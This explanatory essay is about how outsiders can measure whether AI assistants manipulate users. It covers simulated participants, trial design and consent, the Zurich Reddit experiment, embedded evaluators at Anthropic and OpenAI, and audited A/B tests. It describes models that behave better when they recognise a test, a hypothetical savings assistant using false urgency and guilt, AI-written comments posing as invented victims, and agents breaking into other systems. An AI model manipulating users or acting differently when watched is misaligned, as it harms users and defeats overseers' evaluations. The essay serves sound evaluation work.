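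A tester could check a simulator by running it on messages whose effects on people are already known. In Google DeepMind's finance studies, 49% of eligible participants strengthened their belief after talking to the explicitly steered model, compared with 17% after reading cards. Simulated participants should produce a similar gap. They should also roughly reproduce the smaller effects in health, since a simulator in which every chatbot persuades people would match one large effect by luck. The published results may be in the simulator's training data, so predicting the results of new trials would be a better test. Until a simulator passes, the bank could use it to pick out suspicious messages for human testing, but not to clear the assistant.

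### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Test prompts are often tidier and odder than what customers write, and some state that they are part of a study. The standard prompt in FAR.AI's test opens with "This is a research study on persuasion" and ends by telling the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. When the researchers removed both sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still attempted persuasion on 75% of the extreme topics, down from nearly all of them. Because they removed both sentences at once, it is unclear how much of the drop came from removing the mention of a study and how much from removing the life-or-death instruction.

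If a model behaves better in tests, outsiders will underestimate how often it manipulates people. Suppose the savings assistant uses false urgency in 5% of conversations it believes are real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of test conversations, the tester will find false urgency in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8% of them, about a third of the real rate. Running more test conversations would reduce random error but would not correct this bias.

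A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The best way to check is to compare how often it manipulates in tests with how often it does so in real transcripts, which only the developer has. Access to the model's raw reasoning would also help, because the model sometimes writes there that a situation looks artificial, although the absence of such a remark proves little. Without either, a tester can base prompts on conversations that volunteers donate, and check whether a second model can tell the test prompts from the donated ones. Test recognition affects human trials less when the tester has steered the model towards a style, because the model then has explicit instructions, but it remains a problem in trials of the model's ordinary style.

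### Paid participants and longer studies

People in a trial also know they are in one. Paid participants may read more carefully than customers would in everyday use, or they may click through just to collect the fee. They usually have only a dollar or two at stake, and most leave after one session. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to ensure that test results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. He was speaking about AI evaluations in general, but the remark applies well to persuasion.

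Short duration is the easiest of these limits to fix. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each participant used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and discussed personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked, which made nine groups. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

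The engaging voice led to the longest use, at 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. After adjustment for time spent, users of both voices were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. The differences were at most 0.04 points on the four-point loneliness scale and 0.11 on the five-point dependence scale, and they shrank or reversed among heavier users.

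The adjustment weakens these comparisons, because the kind of chatbot affected how long people talked. The starting values for dependence and compulsive use were measured after a week of chatting, when the chatbot could already have influenced them. The instructions for the engaging voice also changed what its replies said, so the voices differed in content as well as sound.

The study's best-known pattern is that heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent. But participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned a duration, so lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but the study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the change.

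The four-week study still showed things that one session could not, such as how daily habits settle. Outsiders can run studies of this length without a developer, as Kirk and colleagues did with an open model. Cooperation with OpenAI allowed the study to test a modified version of a product that people already use. A savings trial with the same design would give participants an assistant for a month, offer the two identical funds more than once, and check later who had switched to the cheaper one.

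### The Reddit experiment and the limits of consent

Outside researchers can reach real users most directly by not telling them they are part of an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. In some comments, the AI posed as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, the researchers first used a model to guess the other user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

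The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it was over and made it public in April 2025. Users were furious, and Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The researchers said in their defence that a person had checked every comment for harm before it was posted, and that the experiment could not have worked if users had known about it.

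That defence has some merit, because users awarded their public "delta", the forum's mark for a reply that changed someone's mind, without knowing they were being studied. However, secrecy did not isolate the effect of style. A comment from a supposed trauma counsellor makes a false claim about who is speaking, and that claim alone may persuade readers. Human commenters also chose which posts to answer, so the comparison between their success and the AI's was not randomized. The researchers could have tested the style of AI comments without inventing any victims.

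Asking for consent changes the result in at least two ways. People who expect a chatbot to influence them may resist it more than they would at home, and those who agree to take part may differ from those who decline. Suppose 40% of the bank's customers agree to join a trial, and urgency raises purchases among them by 2 percentage points. Among the 60% who decline, it would raise purchases by 7 points, perhaps because people who find it hard to say no to a salesman avoid trials. The trial would find an effect of 2 points, while the average for all customers is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 5 points.

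Researchers can reduce the first problem without hiding the study. They can tell people that the trial concerns financial assistants and that some details must wait until the end, then explain everything and let participants withdraw their data. They can also recruit a panel who agree to harmless experiments at unannounced times over the next six months, so that people are less on guard when the urgent message arrives. Neither method reaches people who refuse to join. No method is acceptable for the most dangerous topics, and the FAR.AI researchers say they cannot ethically test whether a model's arguments for terrorism persuade people.

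### Embedded evaluators and the EU Code

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. By late November both had named evaluators, and news reports and announcements described these assignments:

| Evaluator | Company | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | risks, incidents and company practices |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report |
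| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | model evaluations, adversarial testing, and whether models behave as intended |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | OpenAI | alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
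| Goodfire | OpenAI | monitoring of training through the model's internal workings |

None of these assignments is to measure how models influence users. Faculty or Transluce could decide that manipulation falls within its subject, but the descriptions don't require it. The terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* put the initial focus on training and internal use, which is understandable after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. But the harm from a savings assistant occurs outside the developer, among customers.

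Outside evaluators' access also varies widely. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. SecureBio has more limited access and needs approval to publish.

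OpenAI gives assessors less access than the promise suggested. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering training data, source code and discussions with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information to protect its security or intellectual property. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic as saying that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

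Anthropic doesn't give even METR access to customer data. This restriction attracted less criticism than others, but it may be the most serious one for measuring persuasion, because METR can't read real conversations to count how often Claude uses guilt or false urgency. There are good privacy reasons for the rule, but the evaluator could give the company an automated judge to run on its own logs and receive only the totals. To check that the company had run the judge honestly, the evaluator could use ordinary accounts to plant a few hundred conversations with known contents and see whether the totals included them.

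An embedded evaluator could also ask for the results of A/B tests the company has already run on tone. This would take almost no work and expose no customer's messages, and the results might answer the consumer group's question better than any new trial.

Evaluators' financial ties to developers also complicate their independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its work and already runs a joint business group with it. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but it uses the companies' models for free, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Even so, Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give in its November report on how fast the company's research is accelerating.

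The EU's Code of Practice explicitly covers manipulation. Signatories to its safety chapter should generally bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them versions of the model with fewer safeguards, as well as its reasoning where available. Developers can skip the outside evaluation if they show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they look for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could matter for manipulation, since few organisations can run large trials on people. The Code would provide several of the kinds of access listed as missing in the table, but it doesn't give evaluators the power to randomize a product's users.

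### Shared materials and audited experiments

Google DeepMind's trial materials are public, so an outside team could run the same tasks on any company's public model and compare the results directly. The bank's margin test needed 2,900 people per group, or 5,800 in total. At 20 minutes each and $20 an hour, the rate Ibrahim and colleagues paid, paying them would cost about $39,000 before the recruiting platform's fees. A university or consumer group could raise that. Detecting a half-point effect would take 260,000 people and about $1.7 million.

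Repeating trials would also let outsiders settle disagreements that they can otherwise only argue about from charts. FAR.AI pointed out that in Google DeepMind's early trial, the odds of one kind of belief change more than doubled between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, although the difference was not statistically significant. FAR.AI considers greater persuasiveness the most likely explanation. That is the best guess from that trial alone, but a larger trial of both models would be far more informative, and outsiders could run one if Google still offered the older model.

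Developers can train on any test materials that are public. A sensible compromise is to publish the tasks, consent forms and analysis code but have an independent body hold the exact messages privately and write new ones for each round.

None of these methods measures the effect on real customers. The company has to run that experiment itself, and an auditor has to make the result credible. The auditor would register the margin and main outcome in advance, hold the list of who received which version, receive the data directly, and publish the result, whatever it is. Otherwise the company could run five experiments and show the auditor only the most favorable one.

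Such an experiment need not expose anyone to extra pressure. If the assistant already uses urgent language, the bank can remove it for a random half of customers and leave it in place for the rest. A bank with strong evidence that the urgency is harmful should remove it for everyone at once, but software changes often reach customers in stages anyway. If the bank randomly chooses which customers get the calmer assistant in the first week and which get it in the third, everyone receives it and the auditor can compare the two groups' real savings for two weeks, though by then the assistant will have been on sale for some time.
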